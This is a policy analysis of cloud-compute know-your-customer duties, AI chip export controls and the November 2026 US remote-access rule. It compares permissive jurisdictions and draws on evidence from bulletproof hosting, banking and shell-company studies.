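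Malaysia has licensed cloud providers since January 2022, but under a light "class license" that does not require them to establish who controls a customer or to report how much computing it uses. Under its main rule on AI chips, in force since July 2025, companies need a permit to send advanced US-made AI chips out of Malaysia or through it, and must notify the government 30 days ahead. This rule doesn't affect customers who rent chips remotely, so Malaysia is close to a permissive jurisdiction for them.

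Thailand's general internet law is stricter on paper. Its Computer Crime Act of 2007 requires service providers, including hosting companies, to keep enough information to identify each user from the start of the service and to store traffic records for at least 90 days. The maximum fine is 500,000 baht, or about $15,000, less than the price of one top AI chip. Parliament wrote the law to help police trace online offenses. It has no rules on beneficial owners or on reporting large customers, so a provider could comply by recording the name of a shell company. Moonshot's reported training run on GB300s in Thailand took place under this law. Nobody has shown that the provider didn't know who its customer was, and the provider had no duty to turn Moonshot away.

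The United Arab Emirates relies more on agreements with Washington than on a general law about cloud customers. When the two governments announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, they said they would control access to its computing power through know-your-customer checks and reserve it for large US cloud companies and approved providers. A tenant there might face closer checks than in many Western countries, but a private data center elsewhere in the Emirates wouldn't automatically have to apply them.

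Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates also require companies registered there to report their beneficial owners. This could expose a tenant that set up a local shell company, but not one that signed through a company registered in the Cayman Islands.

None of the three countries would be an ideal place to avoid governed chips for long. Malaysia has the weakest tenant rules and plenty of capacity, but its supply of new chips, like Thailand's, depends on US licenses under the November rule. The Emirates have ample power and money, but they accepted American conditions to get the chips.

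### How far risky work would concentrate

Suppose 10,000 companies use large amounts of computing power and 1% of them, or 100, do risky work. Suppose also that a requirement for governed chips leads 60% of the risky companies and 5% of the others to rent abroad. Then 60 risky companies and 495 harmless ones move. About 11% of the companies that move (60 of 555) are risky, compared with 1% of all companies before the requirement. Among the 9,445 that stay, the risky share falls to about 0.4%.

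In general, the risky share of the companies that move is *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*), where *p* is the risky share of all companies, *a* is the fraction of risky companies that move and *b* is the fraction of other companies that move. For a given *p*, the result depends only on the ratio of *a* to *b*. If *a* were 6% and *b* were 0.5%, instead of 60% and 5%, the share would still be 11%, but only 6 risky companies would have moved.

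| Risky companies that move | Other companies that move | Risky share of those who moved |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1% | 38% |
| 60% | 5% | 11% |
| 60% | 20% | 3% |
| 20% | 5% | 4% |
| 5% | 5% | 1% |

Both rates and the 1% are assumptions. The example shows that a modest difference in motive can make the foreign customers much riskier than average even though eight in nine are harmless. A government that treated every company renting abroad as a suspect would be wrong most of the time, and more often still if many companies rented abroad for ordinary reasons, such as a short project or a low price, because that would raise *b*.

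The example also counts companies, not computing power. If the risky companies are mostly small start-ups, they could be 11% of the foreign customers but use only 1% of the chip-hours. If they included one large developer, their share of chip-hours would instead be larger than their share of customers.

The missing numbers can't be estimated from Chinese rentals, because US law barred Alibaba from buying the best chips whether or not its work was dangerous. The ban gave risky and harmless companies the same reason to rent abroad, as in the last row of the table, so the customers in Johor were much like China's AI industry as a whole.

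### Evidence from hosting companies that tolerate abuse

Web hosting customers have had a similar choice for decades. Most hosting companies close the accounts of customers who send spam or spread malware, but a few, known as bulletproof hosts, ignore complaints and charge more for doing so. Because customers choose freely between the two, hosting is a better comparison than Chinese firms under a ban.

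Shue, Kalafut and Gupta (2012), in *Abnormally Malicious Autonomous Systems and Their Internet Connectivity*, measured how concentrated abuse is in particular networks. An autonomous system is a group of internet addresses under one operator, such as a hosting company or an internet provider. The study combined ten widely used blocklists of abusive addresses with its own spam data and matched each address to its network. In some networks, more than 80% of the usable addresses were on a blocklist, and other networks held a large share of all the blocked addresses.

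The 80% figure shows that abusers can be much more concentrated than the 11% in the example above. If 1% of all addresses were abusive, abusers would have to be about 400 times as likely as other customers to pick such a network, whereas the example assumes a ratio of 12. But some operators had many blocked addresses without having the highest share blocked, so abuse was not confined to the worst networks. In the example, many of the 40 risky companies that stayed at home would likewise be customers of large, respectable providers.

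This comparison has several weaknesses. These networks are the most extreme of many thousands, so they are poor evidence about a typical lax provider. Blocklists sometimes cover whole ranges of addresses because of a few bad ones. Many blocked addresses also belong to people who never chose a tolerant host but whose computers were infected by criminals. Moving is also much easier for a spammer, who can rent a server for a few dollars a month and replace it within the hour. A company that needs 1,000 B300s has to find them, wait for them and sign a contract for millions. Companies are therefore probably less likely to move than spammers.

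### Easier to find or harder to reach

If risky work did concentrate abroad, an investigator with the foreign providers' customer lists could find it more easily. In the example, checking all 555 companies that moved would find 60 risky ones, or about one in nine. Checking companies at random before the requirement would have found one risky company per hundred checked. The advantage disappears if the investigator can't get the lists, which is likely in a permissive jurisdiction.

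Investigators could find bulletproof hosts without any such list because spam and malware reach victims who complain, but a training run sends nothing to outsiders who might report it. A power company or satellite images might reveal a large data center, but not what a particular tenant is doing in it. Scher and Thiergart think covert data centers may themselves be hard to detect, and recommend tracking chips instead. They also point out that better methods for training across several sites could let a large run be split among groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each. Risky work could then be concentrated in one country, or with one reseller, and still be spread over many buildings.

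That has already happened in hosting. Noroozian and colleagues (2019), in *Platforms in Everything*, analyzed the internal databases of MaxiDed, a bulletproof host whose servers Dutch police had seized the year before. MaxiDed sold capacity from hundreds of legitimate hosting companies. Its abusive customers all used this one platform to rent servers spread across those companies, most of which had no direct dealings with them. The study found few points in this supply chain where intervention would work, but MaxiDed's profit margins were so thin that a small rise in costs might have ruined the business. Seizing the platform gave police its customer records all at once. A reseller of chip-hours could occupy the same position, and its records would be as valuable.

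How easily a government can reach a tenant also depends on where the tenant is based. The US government had little power over Moonshot in Beijing, so it had to act through chip makers and foreign providers. A Munich company that moves its computing to Malaysia still has its directors, staff and bank accounts in Germany. The European Union's AI Act already requires a developer that intends to sell a general-purpose model in the EU to notify the European Commission if training the model took more than 10²⁵ operations, wherever the chips were. A company that lied about the total would be harder to catch without a German data center to inspect, but a court could still demand its invoices from the provider as evidence. The company would remain within reach of the German authorities unless its owners also moved the business or rented through a firm that nobody could connect to them.

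## What customer checks by cloud providers can establish

The Munich company could escape the German authorities by renting through a firm that nobody could connect to it. Know-your-customer rules are meant to reveal that connection. A good check establishes who the tenant is and who controls it. Finding out what the tenant does with the chips is much harder, and the check doesn't cover its reasons for renting them.

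### From the threshold to a refusal

Egan and Heim modeled their scheme on the checks that banks make on their customers. Suppose the United States had adopted it, and the Munich company asked to rent 5,000 H100s from an American provider.

The full check applies only above a threshold of total computation, which Egan and Heim suggested setting at first to the amount used to train GPT-4. They want warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. With the chip speed and utilization that Sastry and colleagues assume, 5,000 H100s would reach those points in 82 and 131 days and cross the threshold in 164. The provider would have to cut off a customer that crossed the threshold before the check was finished. That should rarely happen, because a customer who wants thousands of connected chips normally has to negotiate with a sales team in advance. At October's price of $2.74 an hour per H100, reaching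 the threshold would cost about $54 million, so few universities or start-ups would ever face the check.

The provider counts all the computing a customer uses, including failed experiments. Egan and Heim estimate that a developer's total use could be two to four times what the final training run needs. A customer could therefore cross the threshold even if training its model took much less computing than the threshold amount, so the count errs on the side of caution.

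To prove that it exists, the company first gives the provider its proof of incorporation, registered address, articles of association, tax number and the names of its directors and senior managers, which the provider compares with government registries. The company then names its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who owns or controls at least 25% of it or exercises substantial control over it. The substantial control criterion matters for a start-up with five equal founders, because none of them reaches 25%. The company also outlines what it wants the computing power for and, where relevant, who will sublet it.

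Next, the provider screens the names against the US sanctions list and the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that need a license to receive certain US goods. It also compares the company with a profile of high-risk customers that the government would draw up. Most of the warning signs Egan and Heim suggest are links to a country of concern, such as an owner based there, a director affiliated with one of its research institutes, or large flows of data to it. A German company with German owners would have none of these. It could still match the profile if the source of its money was unclear or it asked for much more computing power than leading models use.

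If the Munich company matched the high-risk profile, the provider would have to report it to the government, but not necessarily turn it away. The duty to refuse would come from a separate rule, such as the ban Egan and Heim recommend on supplying above-threshold computing to companies on the Entity List without a license. The provider would keep records of the customers it served and those it refused, and would continue to monitor for use that didn't fit the stated purpose. If the company didn't match the profile, the provider would have its name on file but would not report it.

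Egan and Heim make four recommendations to the US government:

1. Set the threshold together with industry and revise it regularly. It should fall if better training methods get the same ability from less computing, and could rise if society becomes better at coping with powerful models.
2. Tell providers exactly what to collect, keep and report, without making them look at customers' code or data.
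3. Build a unit in the Commerce Department that can run the scheme and enforce it. Egan and Heim suggest spot checks on customers, rewards for whistleblowers and penalties large enough to matter.
4. Persuade other countries to adopt matching rules, starting with those that host many data centers, and later set up an international body like the Financial Action Task Force.

### What a provider can observe

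Heim and colleagues interviewed providers and read the privacy policies of large and small ones to find out what data they hold. They then assessed how easily a customer could falsify each kind of data.

| Data | What it helps to establish | Could a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer details, such as name, billing address, payment card and internet address | Identity | Much of it |
| Billing data: which chips, for how many hours | Amount of computing and, roughly, type of work | Hardly at all |
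| Cluster data, such as power draw and traffic between servers | Type and amount of work | In part, by altering the work, probably at a cost in speed |
| Server data, such as how busy each chip and its memory are | Type and amount of work | In part, at a similar cost; only some providers collect it |
| Code, training data and settings | Exactly what the customer is doing | The provider normally has no access |

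A cloud provider can know almost exactly how many chip-hours a customer used, such as 5,000 chips for 164 days, and still be wrong about who the customer is. The data that identify the customer are the easiest to falsify, so the provider needs evidence from outside its own systems to establish identity. Company registries are the cheapest source. For the largest customers, Heim and colleagues point to what banks call enhanced due diligence, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the people behind a company. Such a report would cost little compared with a contract worth tens of millions of dollars.

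Providers can often recognize large-scale training. In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected a leading training run to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular communication among the servers and little outside traffic. A chatbot service, by contrast, exchanges messages with users all day and is busier at some hours than others. Graphics and scientific computing can run on the same chips, but their patterns are recognizable too. The order itself is also a strong hint, because few other customers need so many chips on one fast network.

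The classifiers that detected AI training with 95% accuracy were tested under easier conditions than a provider would face. The researchers generated most of the test data themselves, using more uniform software than real customers do and only a few kinds of hardware. An error rate of 5% is also high when a mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer to the government. Suppose a provider ran such a classifier on 1,000 large jobs, including 20 undeclared training runs, and it misclassified 5% of the training runs and 5% of the other jobs. It would flag 19 of the training runs and 49 innocent jobs. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers ask customers to declare what they are running, compare the declaration with the data, and look more closely where the result is unclear.

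Even a provider that classifies a customer's work correctly learns little about how dangerous it is. Without the code and data, the provider can't tell a model for reviewing contracts from one of similar size for finding flaws in software, or check whether the developer ran a particular safety test. Providers deliberately avoid access to this information because customers want privacy. Heim and colleagues think confidential computing, which protects data even while a chip is processing it, could eventually let customers prove specific facts about their work without revealing the rest. That would require more development and a willing customer.

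A provider also can't see what its tenant rents elsewhere. Egan and Heim propose that providers share information to find customers who split their work among several providers. Because antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors, they recommend that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission publish guidance. They also mention private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. This helps only if the customer is recognizable in both lists, which requires sound identity checks.

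### The US proposal of January 2024

The US government has proposed a version of these duties, originally to stop hackers who rented American servers, attacked from them and moved on before investigators could trace them. On January 19, 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to verify their foreign customers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 extended the planned rules to cover foreign customers who train large AI models and foreign companies that resell US cloud services. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security combined the two orders in a proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, published on January 29, 2024.

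Under the proposal, every US provider would write its own customer identification program. The provider would collect at least each customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. If the customer was a company, the provider would collect the same details for its beneficial owners, identified by the 25% test that Egan and Heim use. The provider would have to verify the identity of foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, but not of Americans.

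Commerce's checks would be broader than those in Egan and Heim's scheme, because they have no threshold and would cover someone renting a single small server. They would also be less thorough. For example, Commerce left out national identification numbers because it thought verifying them would be too burdensome. Egan and Heim had foreseen a combination, with light checks for everyone under the 2021 order and thorough ones for the few customers above the threshold.

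Separately, providers would have to report to Commerce any transaction they knew could allow a foreign customer to train a large AI model that might help with malicious cyber activity. Commerce would define such models by technical conditions, possibly including the amount of computing used. A provider that deliberately avoided learning the facts would count as knowing them. US providers would also have to make sure that their foreign resellers verified their own customers and reported the same kinds of training run.

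If the Munich company rented from an American provider, it would have to prove its identity, and Commerce might receive a report of its training run. A Chicago company that also disliked oversight would give the provider its details, but nobody would have to verify them. The proposal would not apply if either company used a Malaysian provider that owned its chips, because it covers only US providers and resellers of their services. It also excludes US providers' foreign subsidiaries, after commenters argued that including them would go beyond the 2021 order.

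Some commenters doubted that the checks would work, because skilled attackers know how to avoid identity verification. The proposal would also let Commerce prohibit or restrict accounts for particular foreign persons, or for customers in countries that many attackers use. Industry commenters were already warning in 2021, before export controls on AI chips existed, that the threat of such measures would send foreign customers to providers based outside the United States.

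Commerce expected providers to comply within a year of a final rule, but it appears never to have issued one. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the measure as proposed but not enacted, and FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) shows no final rule. The proposal lost part of its legal basis on January 20, 2025, when President Trump revoked Biden's order, which had directed Commerce to require reports on AI training and checks by resellers. The 2021 order is still in force and rests on a national emergency over cyberattacks, which the president extended for another year in March 2026, according to the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026). Commerce could still finish the part of the rule about identifying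 foreign customers.

Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) reports that the US administration has written know-your-customer (KYC) requirements into agreements with particular countries and decisions on particular projects. A January 2026 rule on chip exports to China requires the buyer to use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026). The applicant must also list remote users who are located in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in one of them.

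These rules depend more on who owns a customer than on where it is located. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that its license requirement for advanced chips covers subsidiaries of Chinese companies wherever they operate, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The remote-access rule, which imposes its own due diligence duties, also depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports. A seller or provider therefore has to trace a customer's ownership far enough to rule out a Chinese parent.

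Tan points out that such tracing is needed because only some customers are restricted. If the United States barred all foreigners from its cloud services, providers wouldn't have to distinguish Chinese tenants from others, but they would lose a great deal of business, and many governments would be angry. Tan would reduce the burden by concentrating on companies on the Entity List and their affiliates, and by auditing tenants only when their computing use passes a threshold.

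### Duties in Europe and Asia

Malaysia's light license for cloud providers doesn't require them to find out who controls a customer. In the European Union, the United Kingdom and Singapore, the best-known laws written for cloud providers deal with the security of providers' systems. The EU's NIS2 Directive of 2022, the UK's Network and Information Systems Regulations of 2018 and Singapore's 2024 amendments to its Cybersecurity Act require important providers to manage security risks and report serious incidents, but they require little checking of who the customers are.

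NIS2 requires companies that register domain names to collect the registrant's name and contact details and have procedures to verify them. The EU has thus accepted customer identification for a related industry. The American proposal did the opposite, covering cloud services but not domain registration.

Sanctions law gives cloud providers good reason to screen customers' names, because renting to a company sanctioned by the provider's own country is likely to be illegal. But each government keeps its own list, so a provider in Malaysia may treat a company on a US list as an ordinary customer.

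The EU also requires owners and operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use, installed power and data traffic. The 1,000 B300s in the earlier cost example would draw about four times that threshold, so a regulator could learn from the report that the building existed, but nothing about its tenants.

### Evidence from banks and shell companies

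Banks have had to identify customers and report suspicious activity for decades, under rules that most governments share. Egan and Heim cite estimates that preventing financial crime cost $40.7 billion in the United States and $274.1 billion worldwide in 2022. A scheme for compute would be far cheaper because it would cover so few customers. Banking also provides evidence of how customers and companies behave under such duties.

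Egan and Heim expect customers to try to stay below reporting thresholds by splitting up their use of computing power, as some bank customers did with cash. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. When regulators began to enforce this in the 1980s, some customers split their deposits to avoid the reports, and Congress made the splitting itself a crime. A large training run is harder to split than cash, because the chips need fast links to one another.

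Whether companies apply identity rules at all is harder to measure, since a firm that skips a check seldom says so. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested this in *Global Shell Games* (2012) by contacting firms that form companies for clients. International standards call for such firms to establish who their clients are. The researchers posed by email as consultants who wanted to set up a company, sent more than 7,400 inquiries to more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries, and recorded what identification each firm asked for. Some messages seemed to come from an ordinary low-risk customer, while others contained signs of corruption or terrorist financing, mentioned the rules, or offered extra money for confidentiality.

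In 48% of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it asked for no identity documents. Firms often reacted very little to obvious signs of crime, and reminding them of the rules made them no more likely to comply. An offer to pay extra made them much less likely to demand certified documents.

These percentages leave out firms that didn't answer, some of which may have been refusing. Some firms might also have asked for documents later, before completing a sale. Even so, the experiment is strong evidence that a formal duty can leave a large part of an industry unchanged, and a customer who can write to several firms needs to find only one that doesn't ask for documents.

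Firms in tax havens followed the standard more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. The havens had faced years of international pressure to reform, while the rich countries had mostly applied that pressure. A country's reputation is therefore a poor guide to how strictly its companies will check customers. The result also suggests that a permissive country could become stricter than Germany or the United States if its supply of American chips depended on doing so.

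Compute providers are better able to check a customer than the company-formation firms in the experiment. Those firms earn a small fee from each client and may never speak to one, while a provider about to commit 5,000 chips for half a year negotiates a contract and wants to be sure of getting paid. But the provider also has much more to lose by refusing a customer. ByteDance's business was worth most of a year's revenue to its provider in Norway, a far greater temptation than the extra fee in the experiment.

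A cloud provider can know who its customer is and still not act on it, as Alibaba's use of Megaspeed's chips illustrates. Megaspeed had reportedly borrowed money from Alibaba, so it presumably knew that Alibaba was the real customer behind the shell company. It would have learned little from better identity documents. A duty to report the real tenant to an authority, with penalties for hiding it, would have helped more.

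A provider that doesn't know who owns a customer needs reliable ownership records, but the available records are patchy. When BIS extended its restrictions to majority-owned affiliates of listed companies in September 2025, it warned of "opaque ownership structures and limited access to accurate ownership data in certain jurisdictions", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Warns Industry About Added Compliance Obligations for New 50% Rule* (2025).

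When a customer is an American shell company, a cloud provider has less official data to check than Egan and Heim expected. They hoped for help from a federal register of beneficial owners, which was due to start in January 2024. In March 2025, FinCEN, the Treasury unit that runs the register, exempted companies formed in the United States. American Action Forum's *Week in Regulation* (2026) counts the final version of the exemption among the more significant deregulatory measures of Trump's term. FinCEN has since proposed changing how often banks must collect the same kind of information from business customers, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026).

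### Which buyers would pass

These difficulties all concern customers with something to hide. The Munich company has a real address and owners it can name, and it is not on any list. It can answer every question truthfully, and an honest provider should accept it. Its wish to avoid a meter in its own building is legal, and none of the forms would include a question about it. A stricter identity check would only confirm the company's identity more firmly.

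Even in this case, the check leaves a record linking the company's name to its chip-hours, which an authority with power over the provider could later demand. But to learn of a large training run while it was happening, the authority would need a rule about chip use that applied to customers of every nationality. Heim and colleagues propose a similar rule for the United States, which would extend the reporting of large training runs from foreign customers to domestic ones.

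The table compares the Munich company with buyers that US rules target. The "listed company" is on the US sanctions list or the Entity List and rents under its own name. The "hidden owner" is a similar company that rents through another firm. The verdicts assume that the 2024 proposal is not in force, and "other chips" are from manufacturers outside US control, such as Huawei.

| Buyer | US cloud | Foreign provider with US chips | Foreign provider with other chips |
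|---|---|---|---|
| Listed company | Usually stopped if it is under sanctions, because a name check finds it and the provider may not serve it. The Entity List alone is weaker, since renting out a chip inside the United States is not an export. | Often stopped. The chips' export license or the remote-access rule may forbid the rental, and the provider could lose its supply of chips. | Probably served. Washington can't withhold the chips, and the host country may not recognize the US list. |
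| Hidden owner | Uncertain. A routine check may miss the owner, but a large contract justifies a proper investigation. | Likely to pass unless the provider wants to know. Ownership records may be poor, and one tenant can supply most of its revenue. | Passes. It hardly needs to hide, because the provider has little reason to refuse it under its own name. |
| Unlisted buyer who only dislikes governance | Passes, and should. The provider knows its name and usage, and US authorities can demand both. | Passes, and should. A built-in meter would still count its work, but its name stays with the provider unless local law or a license condition requires a report. | Passes, perhaps without any check. The chip has no US-mandated feature, and an outside authority would struggle to get the provider's records. |

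## The American rule on remote access of November 2026

Until November 2026, a company that needed a US license to send an H100 to Shenzhen did not need one to let a customer in Shenzhen use an H100 in Singapore. The distinction goes back to January 2009, when BIS concluded in an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to its export regulations, a position it repeated in 2014. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's guide to the new rule, describes similar opinions about software. BIS held that a foreigner who ran a program on a US server had not received an export unless they could download the program or obtain its code or a license key.

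In its last days, the Biden administration tried another way to limit computing power abroad. On January 15, 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for some countries, and controlled the unpublished weights of some advanced models. It would also have capped most countries' chip imports, and so limited how much computing power their data centers could rent out. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster, companies were then unsure how much of BIS's earlier guidance still applied, because the rule had absorbed some of it.

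In August 2026, a few weeks after Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training its models in Thailand, The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* reported that officials were preparing a new rule. BIS released it in mid-November, and it took effect on November 19. The press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives its purpose as bringing protections on remote access closer to the existing controls on physical shipments. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.)

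### What needs a license

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license from anyone who exports, reexports or transfers an advanced chip with "knowledge" that it is going to a data center that will supply a significant volume of computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5. That group consists of more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. The control applies to the chip, and the bureau did not declare that renting one out is an export.

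The rule applies wherever the data center is. Some early coverage got this wrong. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes the restrictions as applying to data centers in the embargoed countries, which would exclude those in Johor.

Wiley Rein concludes that the rule narrows the old opinions considerably without overturning them. A provider in Singapore can still rent 100 H100s to a company in Shenzhen without a license, because 100 chips are not a significant volume.

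The control covers advanced AI chips, the boards and servers that contain them, and related software and technology. The main category starts at a TPP of 4,800, low enough to include the A100 from 2020. BIS left out high-bandwidth memory sold on its own. It also removed the usual exception for foreign-made products in which controlled American parts make up only a small share of the value. A single covered chip is enough to bring a server under the control, so a provider can't avoid it by buying servers assembled in Taiwan.

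"Knowledge" in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately avoids finding out. Suppose a server maker sells 2,000 H100s to a Malaysian provider. If the server maker has seen the provider's loan documents, and they name a Shenzhen company as the only customer, the server maker needs a license before it ships. If the provider lies convincingly about who its customer is, the server maker has probably done nothing wrong, but the provider has, because putting the chips to a restricted use also requires a license.

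The headquarters test applies to a customer's ultimate parent company. ByteDance's subsidiary in Norway therefore counts as Chinese, as does the Singaporean shell that Alibaba used in Malaysia, but a German carmaker's research office in Shanghai does not. Exporters and data centers also have to investigate any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries. This duty extends beyond the license test. A Singapore company with a 20% Chinese shareholder isn't automatically a restricted customer, but the provider has to look for that shareholder and work out who controls the company.

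The control still applies after the chips are sold. A data center might import chips to serve local banks and later let a Chinese developer use a large share of them. Its owner or operator then needs a license, even if it bought the chips from someone else and never dealt with an American exporter.

Data centers that already had such customers when the rule came out have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license to keep serving them. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for a provider that plans to buy new chips every year, but much weaker for one that already owns all the chips it wants.

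BIS will review applications case by case and hasn't announced a presumption of denial. Under the same text, it could do anything from refusing nearly all applications to approving them routinely.

### The exemption for recommender systems

Commercial recommender systems, which choose what online shops and social networks show their users, don't need a license because BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. The exemption spares companies such as ByteDance much disruption, but its limits are hard to enforce. A company could rent 5,000 B200s to choose videos for an app and switch them to training a language model the same evening. The change of use would require a license, but the provider doesn't normally see its tenant's code. Power draw and network traffic might not reveal the switch either, because modern recommenders are neural networks that also need training.

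### Licenses for five countries

Separately, exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese customer is involved. BIS says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The rule also restores older license requirements for several groups of countries, including much of the Middle East and Central Asia. Sales to Germany, Japan or Norway don't require a license based on destination alone.

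Companies with a US parent are exempt from the destination license requirement for the five countries if the exporter files regular reports. These are due monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft can therefore bring B300s into Johor without a destination license, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. Microsoft would still need a license under the other part of the rule if it planned to supply ByteDance with a significant volume.

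Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that BIS gives no country-by-country evidence for its choice of countries and doesn't estimate how much more diversion the new licenses would stop than better enforcement of the old ones. The objection is fair, although the choice is easy to understand for Southeast Asia, where most of the known rentals took place. Brazil is harder to explain, as none of the well-documented Chinese rentals were there.

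BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion. It might restrict their exports to the United States, require licenses for chips sent there or lower their standing in the US export-control system. It could also put the people and companies involved on the Entity List or temporarily bar them from receiving US exports. US import restrictions could hurt a host country far more than losing a few data centers. As in the club that Heim and colleagues proposed, access to American chips depends on a government's conduct. But BIS has not specified how much checking a host government must do, while the club's members would agree on common duties for providers.

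### How much computing the limit allows

A "significant" volume is more than 12,000,000 TPP at one data center or at several linked ones. An H100 performs up to 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The limit is therefore about 758 H100s. Renting that many for a year at October's price of $2.74 an hour each would cost about $18 million.

The number is smaller for newer chips. A B200 has a TPP of 36,000 to 40,000, depending on the version, so the limit is 300 to 333 chips. For the B300, Nvidia's main current product, the limit is 200 to 222 chips, or about 25 servers.

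TPP measures speed, so a tenant can stay at the limit for as long as it likes and accumulate computation. If the chips do arithmetic on *b*-bit numbers at a fraction *u* of their peak speed for *d* days, the total number of operations is

(12,000,000 / *b*) × 10¹² × *u* × 86,400 × *d*

The limit allows 2.3 × 10²⁴ 16-bit operations over 90 days at 40% of peak speed. It allows more operations at lower precision, because an 8-bit operation counts half as much toward TPP as a 16-bit one.

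| Precision | Operations in 90 days | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 386 days | 10.6 years |
| 8-bit | 4.7 × 10²⁴ | 193 days | 5.3 years |
| 4-bit | 9.3 × 10²⁴ | 96 days | 2.6 years |

The EU's notification threshold is 10²⁵ operations, and President Biden's revoked executive order on AI set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶. Using 16-bit arithmetic for 90 days, a developer would need about 3,250 H100s to reach the EU threshold, or 4.3 times the limit, and about 32,500 to reach the executive order's, or 43 times the limit.

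The last row of the table is too high, because an H100 has no hardware for 4-bit arithmetic and developers who train at such low precision still do some steps at higher precision to keep the model accurate. The 16-bit row is also too high for B300s. A B300's TPP comes from its very fast 4-bit arithmetic, so 200 of them would reach only about two thirds of the 16-bit figure. All the figures assume 40% utilization. At the 30% that Sastry and colleagues use, the first figure falls to about 1.7 × 10²⁴.

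BIS has set the limit well below the computing power needed to train a leading model from scratch in a reasonable time. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia are too few to train such a model, yet they come to roughly seven times the limit. Egan and Heim would have started at the total computation used for GPT-4, which would take 758 H100s more than two years. A low limit makes it harder to split a big training run into small rentals, but it also covers many customers who couldn't train a leading model.

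Below the limit, a company can still fine-tune an existing model, train a small one or serve a moderate number of users. The rule also lets a company rent from several data centers if they are not "linked". Morrison Foerster says linked data centers are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The definition probably covers a provider that divides one cluster between two buildings on the same campus.

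The rule is less clear about a tenant that rents 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated providers and connects them with its own software. For training, the connections would be slow and the arrangement might count as linked. Serving users requires no connection between sites, because each site can hold a complete copy of the model and answer its share of the questions. A company could gradually build a large service this way.

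Nobody could keep the whole Chinese rental market below the limit, however. The Institute for Progress estimates China's remotely accessible computing power at the end of 2026 at 680,000 to 1.46 million H100 equivalents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). At the central estimate of one million, that computing power would fill about 1,300 separate data centers with 758 H100 equivalents each.

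Law firms also differ in how they summarize whose computing power the limit covers. Wiley Rein refers to "an entity" from a listed country, while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". Ten Chinese start-ups with 100 H100s each would put their provider over the limit if BIS adds up all such customers at a site, but each would be well below it if BIS counts them separately. Companies can send BIS comments until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster recommends commenting on the threshold and the method of aggregation.

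### Sorting tenants by headquarters

The Munich company from the earlier cost example wanted 1,000 B300s, about five times the limit. Its provider needs no license to serve it, because neither the company nor its parent is in a listed country. The same would be true if the company wanted 100,000, and it would be true whether the company went abroad to save money or to avoid metering of a dangerous project.

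One good reason for this design is consistency, since it made little sense to forbid the sale of a chip to a company in Shenzhen but let the same company use that chip remotely. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule on those grounds in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). BIS argues that large amounts of computing power can train and run models that support cyberespionage, weapons development and disinformation. On this view, controlling the capacity is safer than waiting to see what the customer does with it.

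A headquarters test is also practical, because a provider can trace a customer's owners more easily than it can judge how dangerous the customer's work is. And the United States has few other ways to influence a developer in Shenzhen, while one in Munich answers to German courts and European law. The AI Diffusion Rule showed the political difficulty of a broader approach, because it would have affected buyers almost everywhere and so gave almost everyone a reason to oppose it.

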